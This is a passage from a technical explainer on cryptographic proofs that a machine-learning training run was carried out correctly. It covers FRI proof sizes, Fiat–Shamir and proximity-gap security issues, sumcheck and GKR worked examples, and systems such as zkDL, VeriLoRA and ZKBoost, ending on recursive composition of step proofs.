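| Merged polynomial | 22 | 704 | 256 |
| After one fold | 18 | 576 | 256 |
| After two folds | 14 | 448 | 256 |
| After three folds | 10 | 320 | 256 |
| Total | 90 | 2,880 | 1,824 |

Fifty queries take 235 KB, and the polynomial left over after the last fold adds 4 KB. Doubling the length of the run adds 8 KB. Software can shorten the file further by storing each shared hash once, because the paths share many of their hashes near the root.

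### A file that anyone can check

The hospital can check the file whenever it likes and pass it to a regulator or a court. Ray and El Jazmi emphasise that "any party, in any place, at any time" can verify a non-interactive proof. The court needs the verifier software, the training program and the public commitments, but not the operator's cooperation. The proof doesn't record who made it or when, so the operator should also sign and date it.

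An interactive proof convinces only the party that asked the questions. Confidential-DPproof, a system for showing an auditor that a training run included the agreed privacy noise, is interactive, so the auditor has to take part. A recording of the exchange is weak evidence for a third party, since an auditor colluding with the operator could have chosen the questions to fit the answers. However, interaction prevents the operator from privately retrying until a false proof passes, so 40 bits of security may be enough. At rate 1/4, that takes 20 queries rather than 50, assuming each query adds two bits. An interactive proof may therefore be the better choice for a hospital that only wants to satisfy itself.

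### Hash functions or elliptic curves

This kind of proof relies on nobody being able to find collisions in its hash function, and on that function behaving enough like a random oracle. The proof needs no *trusted setup*, in which somebody generates secret numbers and must then destroy them.

The main alternative commits to data with an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together. The prover multiplies each value by its own fixed public point and adds up the results. The sum is a single point of 32 or 48 bytes, however much data it covers. Opening such a commitment to different data requires solving the *discrete logarithm* problem, which means finding the number $k$ from a point $G$ and its multiple $kG$. In KZG, a widely used scheme of this type, a proof of one value of the committed polynomial is also a single point. But KZG needs a trusted setup, and anyone who kept the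 secret number from it could open a commitment to any value. Other elliptic-curve schemes avoid the setup, but their proofs are longer. Xia and colleagues list proofs of under 200 KB for zkLLM, which uses curves without a trusted setup to prove one pass through a language model of up to 13 billion parameters.

A large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem with Shor's algorithm, but public demonstrations are still small. Project Eleven (2026) awarded a prize in April 2026 for breaking a 15-bit elliptic-curve key, the largest broken publicly to that date. A laptop can try all 32,768 possibilities for a key of that size almost instantly, and real keys have about 256 bits. A quantum computer large enough to break them would also cast doubt on proofs made before it existed. A court that receives an elliptic-curve proof in 2045, for example, would want evidence that the file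 existed before anyone could forge it.

No comparable quantum attack on hash functions is known, and longer outputs offset the speed-up from quantum search. Researchers therefore describe hash-based proofs as "plausibly post-quantum". Ray and El Jazmi make this claim for their regression proof, but they rely on the underlying construction and did not analyse a quantum attacker themselves. Some systems save space by wrapping a long hash-based proof in a short elliptic-curve one, but the short proof is then only as secure as the curve.

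### Programs that predict the hash

In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov found an attack on a standard argument based on GKR, a protocol that checks a computation one layer at a time. The attack exploits the fact that a real hash function, unlike a random oracle, is a short public program. The blog post *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) presents the result as a warning that ideal models can make cryptographers confident in schemes that are insecure in practice. The result matters for machine learning because, according to Xia and colleagues, most provers for large models belong to the GKR family.

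The attack uses a program that contains the hash function. The program can therefore compute the challenge that the verifier will derive and choose its intermediate values so that a false claim passes at that one challenge. This would be impossible with a true random oracle, which has no code to copy. Khovratovich and his coauthors showed that, for any program and any desired output, they can write a second program that always behaves like the first and still produce an accepted proof that the second program gave the desired output.

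The attack requires the operator to choose the program, so a hospital that writes its own training code is not exposed to it. If the hospital accepts the operator's code instead, it could not detect the attack by running that code. It also cannot ban hash functions from the program, because the proof has to hash the records to show that they match the commitment $c_D$. Using one hash function for the data and another for the challenges would help, because an auditor could then treat any appearance of the second as suspicious, except in proofs that check earlier proofs, which have to compute it.

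Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the vulnerable situations "highly contrived" and does not expect attacks on real systems. That seems right for programs the customer wrote. But the result rules out a general theorem that Fiat–Shamir is safe with a real hash function, so confidence in the method has to come partly from the lack of attacks on ordinary programs.

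A simpler mistake has turned up in working software. In 2022 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a class of flaws it named Frozen Heart, which allowed forged proofs in several implementations. The usual cause is a transcript that omits part of the public statement. Suppose a verifier merges two claims about the four-row trace, that the last weight is $v$ and the one before it is $u$, into one check:

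$$(7-v)+\alpha\,(6-u)=0.$$

If the transcript omits $v$ and $u$, the operator can learn $\alpha$ before choosing them. With $\alpha=10$, for example, it can claim a last weight of 17 and a previous weight of 5, since $-10+10=0$. Adding both numbers to the transcript before hashing it fixes the flaw, because changing either number then changes $\alpha$.

### The conjectures behind the number of queries

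A system can hash everything correctly and still make too few queries to be secure. Designers justified low query counts with versions of the proximity-gap conjectures that Crites and Stewart, among others, disproved in late 2025. The disproved versions also covered STIR and WHIR, two newer protocols that do the same job as FRI with fewer queries.

According to Mohnblatt's *Proximity Gaps* (2025), six papers on the subject appeared within one week, and three of them disproved some version of the conjecture. One of the three, *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025), also improved the proven bounds below the Johnson radius. The proven settings end at that radius. Mohnblatt describes the region close to $1-\rho$ as unsafe and says nobody knew whether the region in between was safe.

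Moving a system from the unsafe region to the nearest settings that nobody had refuted would increase its proof size by 2–3%. Moving it to the proven region would roughly double both proof size and verification time. Neither change would affect proving time much, since that depends mainly on the rate. To reach a proven 100 bits of security, the 240 KB proof estimated above would need 100 queries instead of 50 and would grow to about 475 KB.

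The disproofs reduced the margin of safety. A system advertised at 100 bits might have only 80, according to ETHPanda's *zkEVM 竞速结束*, a Chinese translation of Kadianakis's *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (2025). For comparison, Bitcoin miners together compute around $2^{70}$ hashes a second, enough to reach $2^{80}$ in under 20 minutes. Their machines could not be used for this attack, and each forgery attempt takes more than one hash, but the figure shows why 80 bits makes cryptographers nervous.

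Kadianakis was writing for the Ethereum Foundation, which wants to use zkVMs to check blocks of transactions, where a forged proof could create money from nothing. The foundation responded by setting deadlines. *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) gave teams until May 2026 to reach 100 bits of provable security with proofs of at most 600 KiB, and until December to reach 128 bits with at most 300 KiB. At rate 1/4, the estimate above gives about 590 KiB for 128 proven bits, nearly twice the December limit. An operator could instead encode at rate 1/16, where each query is worth two proven bits. This reduces the proof to about 320 KiB, or under 300 KiB once the paths share their upper hashes, but the operator has to encode and hash four times as many values.

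The settings that had been neither proven nor refuted seemed likely to stay unexplored for a long time. Crites and Stewart had shown that a good enough proximity-gap theorem for these settings would also settle how many codewords can lie near a given list, the problem of *list decoding*. The Johnson radius had been the benchmark for list decoding for about three decades. The foundation set up a Proximity Prize, and *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) laid out the questions.

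The main ones were settled in September 2026. In *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity*, Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues (2026) solved list decoding over prime fields up to any fixed margin below $1-\rho$, however small. Jeronimo (2026) extended the method to proximity gaps in *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*. In *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity*, Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi (2026) credit AI assistance for both results and give a simpler account that also covers many extensions of prime fields. The theorems are consistent with the 2025 counterexamples, because the margin below $1-\rho$ in those counterexamples shrinks as the lists get longer.

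These theorems don't yet let anyone go back to fewer queries. Jeronimo shows that for a list of $n$ values, at most $n^C$ of the verifier's possible challenges are bad, meaning they could make a false list look valid. The exponent $C$ depends on the margin, and he does not claim that it is practical. RISC Zero draws its challenges from about $2^{124}$ possibilities, and its longest traces give $n=2^{26}$. Keeping the risk below $2^{-100}$ would require fewer than $2^{24}$ bad challenges, so $C$ would have to be less than 1. Even the classical theorems, which cover much smaller distances, allow about $n$ bad challenges.

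Two results from November 2026 show further limitations. *Combinatorial limitations of list-decoding Reed-Solomon codes* (2026) constructs codes over prime fields in which the number of codewords near a given list grows with the list's length, at distances well below the limit. At rate 1/3, for example, this happens at a distance of about 1/2, while the limit is 2/3. Some recent systems use binary fields because computers handle them quickly. For these fields, *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no general bound of Jeronimo's form can hold beyond the Johnson radius.

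Chiesa and colleagues also offer a way to reduce the number of bad challenges. Existing protocols merge two lists $f$ and $g$ as $f+\alpha g$, and the risk of a bad $\alpha$ grows with the length of the lists, which can cost 20 to 30 bits of security. They use two random numbers and merge the lists as

$$f(x)+(\alpha+\beta x)\,g(x).$$

For about a million positions and a field of $2^{128}$ elements, the method's bound on the risk is about $2^{-122}$, while the classical bound for ordinary merging is $2^{-108}$, even at shorter distances. In a small example protocol, the change allows a smaller field and shortens the prover's response from 80 to 68 KiB, but the verifier does one more multiplication for each position it opens. The method stays below the Johnson radius, so it doesn't reduce the number of queries.

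### Bugs and machine-checked proofs

The programs that implement these protocols have had simpler faults, usually a missing equation of the kind described earlier. Xue and colleagues note that such gaps in deployed systems have let attackers forge transactions and bypass verification entirely. In 2025 RISC Zero added a missing equation, without which a dishonest prover could make the simulated processor read one register in place of another. An instruction could then take the same number for both its inputs, so a division could return 1 regardless of which numbers the program meant to divide. In a training run, that could alter any step that divides by a batch size or a scale.

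Some of the theory now has proofs checked by Lean, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. zkSecurity's *Lean4 formalization of "A Simplified Round-by-round Soundness Proof of FRI"* covers the property that protects against retrying one round at a time. An AI agent has also written a full Lean proof of FRI's security with explicit error bounds, in about 2,000 lines. The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) describes a public contest that began in August 2026, in which people use AI agents to work on one Reed–Solomon problem. Lean checks each entry, and the best proven bound rises toward a target of 128 bits.

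A Lean theorem about FRI would not have revealed RISC Zero's register bug, because the theorem assumes that the equations describe the processor correctly. It also doesn't show that the verifier on the hospital's computer follows the protocol. The hospital can check the same file with a second, independently written verifier. This may reveal an error in either verifier, but not a constraint missing from the equations they both use. If developers later add a missing constraint, the operator has to prove the run again, because the old proof didn't check that constraint. The contract should therefore require the operator to keep the dataset, seed and starting weights after delivering the model.

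## Proving the matrix arithmetic of a training step with the sumcheck protocol

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices. For example, suppose a layer turns 1,024 inputs into 1,024 outputs and trains on batches of 64 examples. To compute its outputs, the operator multiplies a 64×1,024 matrix of inputs by a 1,024×1,024 matrix of weights, which takes about 67 million multiplications. The operator then applies an activation function such as ReLU to only 65,536 numbers. Computing the gradients takes two more matrix products of the same size. The three products account for over 99% of the layer's multiplications in a training step.

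A general circuit would contain a separate equation for each of these 201 million multiplications, and the prover would have to commit to every partial product. But the input and output matrices of the three products together have only about 2.4 million entries. This gap grows with the size of the model. Xia and colleagues estimate that one forward pass of a 7-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens takes around $10^{13}$ multiplications, each followed by an addition.

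The *sumcheck protocol*, from around 1990, checks a matrix product without writing down the partial products. It works because each entry of the product is a sum, and a prover can reduce a claim about a very large sum to a claim about one value of a polynomial.

### Matrices as polynomials

To use sumcheck, the prover treats each matrix as a polynomial. It writes the row and column numbers in binary, so that in a 2×2 matrix $M$ the entries are $M_{00}$, $M_{01}$, $M_{10}$ and $M_{11}$. The *multilinear extension* of $M$ is

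$$\tilde M(x,y)=M_{00}(1-x)(1-y)+M_{01}(1-x)y+M_{10}\,x(1-y)+M_{11}\,xy.$$

When $x$ and $y$ are 0 or 1, three of the four terms vanish and the formula gives the matching entry. But $x$ and $y$ can also be any other numbers in the field, so the formula extends the matrix beyond its own entries. For a table $f$ with $2^n$ entries, the general definition is

$$\tilde f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{b\in\{0,1\}^n} f(b)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(b_ix_i+(1-b_i)(1-x_i)\big).$$

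The product equals 1 when $x=b$ and 0 at every other string of bits. The extension is called multilinear because each variable has degree at most 1. If two tables differ in even one entry, their extensions agree at a random point with probability at most $n/|\mathbb F|$, where $|\mathbb F|$ is the size of the field.

### Sumcheck on a 2×2 product

Suppose the operator claims that $AB=C$ for

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

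The extensions of these matrices are

$$\tilde A(u,w)=1+2u+w,\quad \tilde B(w,v)=5+2w+v,\quad \tilde C(u,v)=19+24u+3v+4uv.$$

The rule for multiplying matrices carries over to them:

$$\tilde C(u,v)=\tilde A(u,0)\,\tilde B(0,v)+\tilde A(u,1)\,\tilde B(1,v).$$

Both sides are linear in $u$ and in $v$. If they agree for all four combinations of 0 and 1, they agree everywhere, so the verifier can test all four entries of $C$ with one random choice of $u$ and $v$. With arithmetic modulo 97, the protocol runs as follows:

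1. The verifier picks $u=5$ and $v=7$. It computes $\tilde C(5,7)=19+120+21+140=300$, which is 9 modulo 97.
2. The prover has to show that the sum on the right is also 9. It replaces the 0 or 1 in the sum with a variable $w$ and sends the polynomial $g(w)=(11+w)(12+2w)$, which is $35+34w+2w^2$ modulo 97.
3. The verifier adds $g(0)=35$ and $g(1)=71$. The total is 106, or 9, as claimed.
4. The verifier picks a random number, say 3, and computes $g(3)=155$, which is 58.
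5. For the final check, the verifier needs $\tilde A(5,3)=14$ and $\tilde B(3,7)=18$. Their product is 252, which is also 58, so it accepts.

If the operator had changed the last entry of $C$ from 50 to 51, the verifier would have computed $\tilde C(5,7)=335$, which is 44 modulo 97. The honest polynomial $g$ adds up to 9, so the operator would have had to send a different one. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so the random number in step 4 would have exposed the false one with probability at least 95/97. The change would also have gone undetected if $u$ or $v$ had been 0 in step 1, because the extensions of the two versions of $C$ are equal there. Real systems use fields large enough to make both risks negligible.

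A 2×2 product needs one round because one bit is enough to number the two terms of each sum. In general, the prover claims that

$$S=\sum_{b\in\{0,1\}^{\ell}}f(b_1,\dots,b_\ell).$$

In round $i$, the prover sums $f$ over all the later variables and sends the result as a polynomial $g_i$ in the $i$th variable. The verifier checks that $g_i(0)+g_i(1)$ equals the current claim, picks a random $r_i$ and takes $g_i(r_i)$ as the next claim. After $\ell$ rounds, the verifier needs only the value $f(r_1,\dots,r_\ell)$ to check the last claim. If $f$ has degree at most $d$ in each variable, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most $\ell d/|\mathbb F|$.

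In the layer with 1,024 inputs, each output is a sum of 1,024 terms, so the protocol takes ten rounds and the prover sends about 30 numbers. The prover first uses the random $u$ and $v$ to reduce the two matrices to two lists of 1,024 numbers, which takes about 1.1 million multiplications. The lists then halve in length each round. The prover does about a sixtieth as many multiplications as the matrix product requires, but each one is slower because it uses field arithmetic.

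### Chaining layers with GKR

The final check above needs $\tilde A(5,3)$, and $A$ may itself be the output of an earlier layer. Suppose that $A=XW$, with

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The claim $\tilde A(5,3)=14$ can then start another sumcheck:

$$\tilde X(5,0)\,\tilde W(0,3)+\tilde X(5,1)\,\tilde W(1,3)=1\times4+5\times2=14.$$

This ends with one value each of $\tilde X$ and $\tilde W$, which the verifier checks against the input data and the weights. The prover never has to commit to $A$.

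The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, applies this idea to any computation arranged in layers of additions and multiplications. It starts with a claim about the output and works back to the inputs, using a sumcheck to turn a claim about each layer into claims about the layer before it.

Activation functions and truncation interrupt the chain because neither is a sum of products. At each interruption, the prover must commit to values and prove the step with bit decompositions or lookup tables. Matrix products need relatively few of these steps. In the layer with 1,024 inputs, the prover can add up each output's 1,024 products exactly and truncate only the sum, provided the sum stays below the modulus. This reduces the number of truncations from 67 million to 65,536.

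### Polynomial commitments and the IOP model

At the end of a sumcheck protocol, the verifier still has to check a few values, such as $\tilde W(6,3)$. Computing them from the full matrices would require reading every weight and every record. A *polynomial commitment* avoids this. The prover fixes a polynomial by sending a short string and can later prove the polynomial's value at any point.

Combining sumcheck with matrix commitments gives a variant of the interactive oracle proof. The committed matrices are the prover's long messages, and the polynomials from the sumcheck rounds are short messages that the verifier reads in full. The verifier asks for the value of a long message's extension at a random point, rather than reading single positions of the message. All the verifier's choices are random numbers, so the prover can apply the Fiat–Shamir transform and put the whole proof in one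 file.

Sun and colleagues use Hyrax, an elliptic-curve commitment scheme that needs no trusted setup. The length of a commitment grows with the square root of the number of entries, so a matrix of about a million weights takes roughly 1,000 curve points, or 48 KB at 48 bytes each. Hash-based commitments also work with sumcheck. Xia and colleagues tried both kinds on a single block of a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. The hash-based version took 9.3 seconds to prove, compared with about 14 seconds for the elliptic-curve versions, and less than half as long to verify. But its proof was about seven times larger, at 6.6 MB. The versions used different fields, so the commitment scheme may not account for the whole difference.

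The sumchecks do not prove that the computation was correct unless the software also checks that their final values come from the agreed weights. Xia and colleagues found that a refactored release of zkLLM, the language-model prover, lacked this check. When they changed only the weights, the proof still passed.

### One full training step

In one layer of a neural network, let $X$ be the inputs for a batch, $W$ the weights, and $Z=XW$ the result before the activation function. The backward pass starts with $G_Z$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $Z$. From it the operator computes the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the layer below. Each product then has its own sum:

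| Part of the step | Matrix equation | Claim at random $u$ and $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | $Z=XW$ | $\tilde Z(u,v)=\sum_j\tilde X(u,j)\,\tilde W(j,v)$ |
| Gradient for the weights | $G_W=X^{\top}G_Z$ | $\tilde G_W(u,v)=\sum_i\tilde X(i,u)\,\tilde G_Z(i,v)$ |
| Gradient for the layer below | $G_X=G_ZW^{\top}$ | $\tilde G_X(u,v)=\sum_k\tilde G_Z(u,k)\,\tilde W(v,k)$ |
| Weight update | $W'=W-\eta G_W$ | $\tilde W'(u,v)=\tilde W(u,v)-\eta\,\tilde G_W(u,v)$ |

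The symbol $\top$ denotes the transpose, which swaps rows and columns. The transpose needs no separate proof, because the extension of $X^{\top}$ at $(u,i)$ equals the extension of $X$ at $(i,u)$. The weight update contains no summation, so the verifier can check it with one value of each matrix's extension. With fixed-point numbers, the prover must also show that it truncated $\eta G_W$ correctly.

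In Sun and colleagues' system, zkDL, the prover commits to the data, the weights before and after each step, and the weight gradients. It also commits to the binary digits of $Z$ and of the gradient that comes back to each ReLU. These digits replace a lookup table, but with 32-bit numbers they add 64 committed bits per activation at each step. Proofs for networks with smoother functions, such as softmax, use lookup tables instead, also between two matrix products.

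Other operations multiply two matrices entry by entry, for instance when the backward pass multiplies each gradient by the slope of the activation function. Sumcheck can prove these too. For $Y$ with entries $Y_i=P_iQ_i$, the claim is

$$\tilde Y(u)=\sum_i\beta(u,i)\,\tilde P(i)\,\tilde Q(i),$$

where $\beta(u,i)$ is the product from the definition of the multilinear extension.

### Logistic regression in 2023

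In 2023, Garg and colleagues published one of the earliest working proofs of training. Their system proves the training of a logistic regression model, a simple model that combines the features of a record into one score and turns the score into a probability. An earlier hash-based system, Ligero++, ran out of memory on a 64 GB machine at about 2,000 records, and it proved only that a linear model fitted the data well, not how the operator had trained it.

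Garg and colleagues build on *secure multi-party computation* (MPC) instead of GKR. MPC lets several parties compute on data that is split among them so that no small group can see it. In "MPC in the head", the prover simulates all the parties, for example 128 of them, and commits to what each one saw. The verifier picks some parties at random and checks that they behaved correctly, while the other parties' pieces remain secret.

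This makes truncation easy to check. To divide 120 by 16 and round to a whole number, the parties add a secret mask, say $16{,}005=16\times1{,}000+5$, and reveal only the total, 16,125. Dividing the total by 16 leaves a remainder of 13, so the result is $(120+5-13)/16=7$. With a mask of 16,009, the same calculation gives 8. The exact answer is 7.5, and the mask determines whether it rounds up or down. Two honest runs can therefore produce slightly different weights unless the agreed random numbers include the masks.

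On its own, this technique gives proofs as large as the computation. Garg and colleagues shorten them by proving each party's additions and multiplications with a succinct argument based on FRI. Their results for the dataset of 262,144 records were:

| Phase | Prover | Verifier | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data checks | 3,690 s | 2.5 s | 5.3 MB |
| Online (training) | 518 s | 24 s | 196 MB |
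| Offline (preparing random values) | not measured | not measured | under 140 MB |

The data checks depend only on the dataset, so the operator can reuse them when training another model on the same records. The online phase took about 45 times as long as training in the 128-bit field, and over 500 times as long as the ordinary one-second run. Verification also took far longer than training, so such a proof is useful mainly to a regulator who is not allowed to see the data and cannot repeat the run. The prover does not have to keep the whole computation in memory, a requirement that is the main obstacle for many other systems.

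### Proving all layers at once with zkDL

Sun and colleagues designed zkDL for deeper networks and ran it on graphics processors. They released a preprint in 2023 and published the paper in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2025. The central idea is that the prover has to commit to the values at each ReLU anyway, so it can check each layer without waiting for the result from the next one. It can also stack matrices of the same size from different layers and training steps and run one sumcheck for all of them.

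The two small products above, $XW=A$ and $AB=C$, show how this works. Let $n=0$ stand for the first product and $n=1$ for the second. The verifier keeps $u=5$ and $v=7$ and picks a random number, 3, to combine the results. It gives $\tilde A(5,7)=18$ a weight of $1-3=-2$ and $\tilde C(5,7)=9$ a weight of 3. The combined claim is $-36+27=-9$, or 88 modulo 97. Two rounds check it:

1. The prover sends a polynomial in $n$, $g_1(n)=61+65n+57n^2+38n^3$. The verifier confirms that $g_1(0)+g_1(1)=61+27=88$. It picks 2 and gets $g_1(2)=44$.
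2. The prover sends a polynomial in the inner index $j$, $g_2(j)=69+66j+34j^2$. The verifier confirms that $g_2(0)+g_2(1)=69+72=141$, which is 44. It picks 3 and gets $g_2(3)=88$.

The first round has merged the two left-hand matrices into $-X+2A$ and the two right-hand ones into $-W+2B$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\5&7\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}9&10\\12&14\end{pmatrix}.$$

The extensions of the two stacks are 15 at $(5,3)$ and 46 at $(3,7)$. The combining weight is now 8, and $8\times15\times46=5{,}520$, which is 88 modulo 97, so the verifier accepts both products using one value from each stack.

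Merging 1,024 stacked products would take ten rounds, instead of the one round needed for two. The sumcheck part of the proof therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of products, and the Hyrax commitments grow with the square root of that number. Layers can safely share random numbers because the operator commits to all the matrices before learning those numbers.

Sun and colleagues tested zkDL on an 8-layer network with just over 10 million parameters, using batches of 64 small colour images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Proving one update took less than a second. They considered it the first such system to work on networks with millions of parameters. Stacking works best when many layers have the same shape and the activation function is as simple as ReLU. Large language models have many layers of the same shape, but their activation functions are more complex than ReLU.

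### Fine-tuning language models

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoRA*, adapted this approach to *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune a language model. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds a product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, and $B$ has eight columns, the operator trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The work of proving falls by much less, because the examples still pass through the whole model and the gradients pass back through its layers, and the operator must prove all those matrix products. In the VeriLoRA tests, the update took only a fraction of a second to prove. The main saving is that the large weights never change, so the operator can commit to them once and reuse the commitment at every step.

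VeriLoRA proves the matrix products with sumcheck and the activation functions with lookup tables of $2^{16}$ entries. The exponentials in softmax would need a much larger table, so the prover splits each exponent into five digits. It then looks up an exponential for each digit and multiplies the results, since $e^{-(a+b)}=e^{-a}e^{-b}$. VeriLoRA also uses lookups for transposed matrices and entry-by-entry products, which zkDL handles with sumcheck alone.

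Liao and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. Each step trained on a single piece of text. Proving a step took from 122 seconds for the smallest model to 249 seconds for the slowest 13-billion-parameter model, and verifying it took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds. Committing to the weights took another 156 to 554 seconds, and the commitments were 136 to 233 MB.

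The length of the text makes a large difference, but the paper does not give it. Xia and colleagues, who share an author with VeriLoRA, ran the public code again at several lengths:

| Model and length of text | Proving one step | Verifying it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 64 tokens | 38 s | 11.6 s |
| 7 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | 253 s | 39.7 s |
| 13 billion parameters, 64 tokens | 45 s | 12.8 s |
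| 13 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | 327 s | 46.9 s |

The shortest verification took three times as long as the longest one in the original paper. For the 7-billion-parameter model, proving values of the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds at every length, while the time for the intermediate values rose from 6 to 55 seconds as the length increased.

How much slower proving is than plain training is less clear. Liao and colleagues put the difference at about three orders of magnitude, but their figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, 122 seconds for proving and 0.89 seconds for plain training, give a factor of 137. Xia and colleagues report factors of 5,000 to 11,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model. At 2,048 tokens, their ratio implies that a plain step takes 23 milliseconds. Even at its rated peak speed, the A100 would need about 90 milliseconds for the forward pass alone, so the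 plain measurement probably covers only part of the model.

The protocol as published also lacks some conditions that a sound proof needs. Its equation for matrix products adds all the entries with equal weight instead of weighting them by a random $u$ and $v$. A false $C$ with 20 and 21 in its top row, instead of 19 and 22, would pass because the sum is the same. For softmax, the paper lists no check that the probabilities in each row add up to 1, so a prover could scale a whole row up or down. The gradient formula omits the shortcut that carries part of the signal around each layer's feed-forward block. The software may handle these points correctly, but a customer would need to have the code audited before relying on its proofs.

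All these times are for single steps. Fine-tuning takes many steps, and the operator must also prove that each one starts from the weights the last one produced. Abbaszadeh and colleagues do this in Kaizen by proving inside each new proof that the earlier proofs were valid.

### Decision trees

The hospital's records form a table, and for tables of moderate size XGBoost often predicts better than a neural network. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another instead of training a fixed set of weights by gradient descent. Most of the work is adding and comparing numbers, so sumcheck for matrix products is of little help in proving it.

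To build a tree, XGBoost gives each record a gradient $g$, the predicted probability minus the true answer, and a second number $h$, which measures how fast the gradient changes. For every possible split, it computes a score, called the gain. Let $G$ and $H$ be the sums of the two numbers over a group of records. Leaving out constants, XGBoost gives the group the value

$$q=\frac{G^2}{H+\lambda},$$

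where $\lambda$ is a constant that discourages extreme values. The gain is $q$ for the left side plus $q$ for the right side, minus $q$ for both sides taken together.

Suppose two of four patients needed readmission and the model starts by giving everyone a probability of 0.5. The gradients are −0.5 for the two readmitted patients and 0.5 for the others, and $h$ is 0.25 for all four. With $\lambda=1$, a split that separates the two groups has a gain of $1/1.5+1/1.5=1.33$, while one that puts a patient from each group on each side has a gain of 0.

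A proof has to show that every split in the finished model has the highest gain of all the candidates at its branching point. With 54 features and 128 intervals for each, a branching point has about 6,900 candidates. A tree of depth 5 has 31 branching points, so 100 trees require about 21 million comparisons.

Checking each tree from its leaves upward, as Melissaris and colleagues do in ZKBoost, saves the prover from having to sort the records secretly into left and right at every branch. The prover shows which leaf each record reaches and adds up the gradients for each leaf and interval. It gets the sums for higher branches by adding those of the branches below, then proves that every split has the highest gain and every leaf the right value. To check the sums themselves, the protocol uses an equation between fractions like the one for lookups. If record $j$ belongs in interval $a_j$ and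 has gradient $v_j$, the totals $T_i$ must satisfy

$$\sum_j\frac{v_j}{X+a_j}=\sum_i\frac{T_i}{X+i}$$

at a random $X$. To hide the shape of the trees, the prover fills unused branches with dummy splits.

ZKBoost is interactive and relies on *vector oblivious linear evaluation* (VOLE), which gives the prover and the verifier matching random values that serve as commitments and need little computation. Proving is fast for this kind of work, but the two sides must exchange a lot of data. For 100 trees of depth 5, using one processor thread on a fast local network, ZKBoost took 19 minutes on a breast cancer dataset with 569 records and 53 minutes on about 40,000 records of forest cover. The larger run exchanged 154 GB of data, although the records would fit in less than 20 MB.

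The running time grows in proportion to the number of trees but depends much less on the number of records. Melissaris and colleagues also adapted the method to random forests, whose trees do not depend on one another, and compared it with an earlier system, Sparrow. On 262,144 records, their version took 26 minutes and Sparrow took 155. But Sparrow, unlike ZKBoost, produces a proof that anyone can check later. Melissaris and colleagues suggest replacing VOLE with a succinct, non-interactive proof system, which would let anyone check ZKBoost's proofs too but make proving slower.

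## Joining many steps into one proof, and what a whole run costs

The sumcheck proofs described so far mostly cover a single training step, and the hospital's order has 3,000. An operator could pass 3,000 separate checks without training the model, for example by proving the first step 3,000 times, so the proofs also have to show that each step started where the previous one ended.

### One proof per step

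The simplest way to connect the steps is with commitments. Let $c_t$ be a commitment to the weights and the optimiser's state after step $t$. The proof for the next step, $\pi_{t+1}$, has the public values $c_t$, $c_{t+1}$, $t$ and the dataset commitment $c_D$. It shows that the operator knows the contents of $c_t$ and $c_{t+1}$, and that the agreed program turns the first into the second using the batch for that step. The customer verifies all the proofs and checks that the commitment at the end of each is the one at the start of the next, that $c_0$ matches the agreed base model, and that $c_T$ matches the delivered weights.

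In the fixed-point example from earlier, where the stored weight went from 8 to 16, 19 and 21, the three proofs link the commitments like this:

$$\mathrm{Com}(8)\to\mathrm{Com}(16)\to\mathrm{Com}(19)\to\mathrm{Com}(21).$$

If the operator repeated the first proof, the customer would see a link ending in Com(16) followed by one starting at Com(8) and reject the chain. The step number $t$ has to be public because it determines the batch and the learning rate. Otherwise, the operator could use an early step's large learning rate near the end of the run.

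This method adds little to the operator's work, but the customer's work grows with the length of the run. For the fine-tuning system VFT, Akgül and colleagues measured 220 KB of proof and 7.6 milliseconds of checking per step, so 10,000 steps would require 2.2 GB of proofs and 76 seconds of checking. VeriLoRA also proves each fine-tuning step separately. On the longest texts that Xia and colleagues tested with its 13-billion-parameter model, checking took 46.9 seconds per step, which would add up to more than five days for 10,000 steps.

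### Proving that the previous proof was valid

*Recursive composition* reduces all of this to one proof. A verifier is itself a program, so the operator can prove that it ran the verifier and that the verifier accepted:

1. The operator proves the first step. Call this proof $\Pi_1$.
2. For the second step, it runs a larger program that performs the training step and also runs the verifier on $\Pi_1$. It proves that both succeeded, which gives $\Pi_2$.
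3. It continues in the same way. The proof $\Pi_{t+1}$ covers the step from $c_t$ to $c_{t+1}$ and the verifier's acceptance of $\Pi_t$.
4. After the last step, the operator sends only $\Pi_T$.

If $\Pi_T$ is valid, the last step was correct and a valid $\Pi_{T-1}$ existed, so the step before it was also correct, and so on back to $c_0$. Cryptographers call this *incrementally verifiable computation*. The final proof is no longer than the earlier ones, and the operator can stop after any step.

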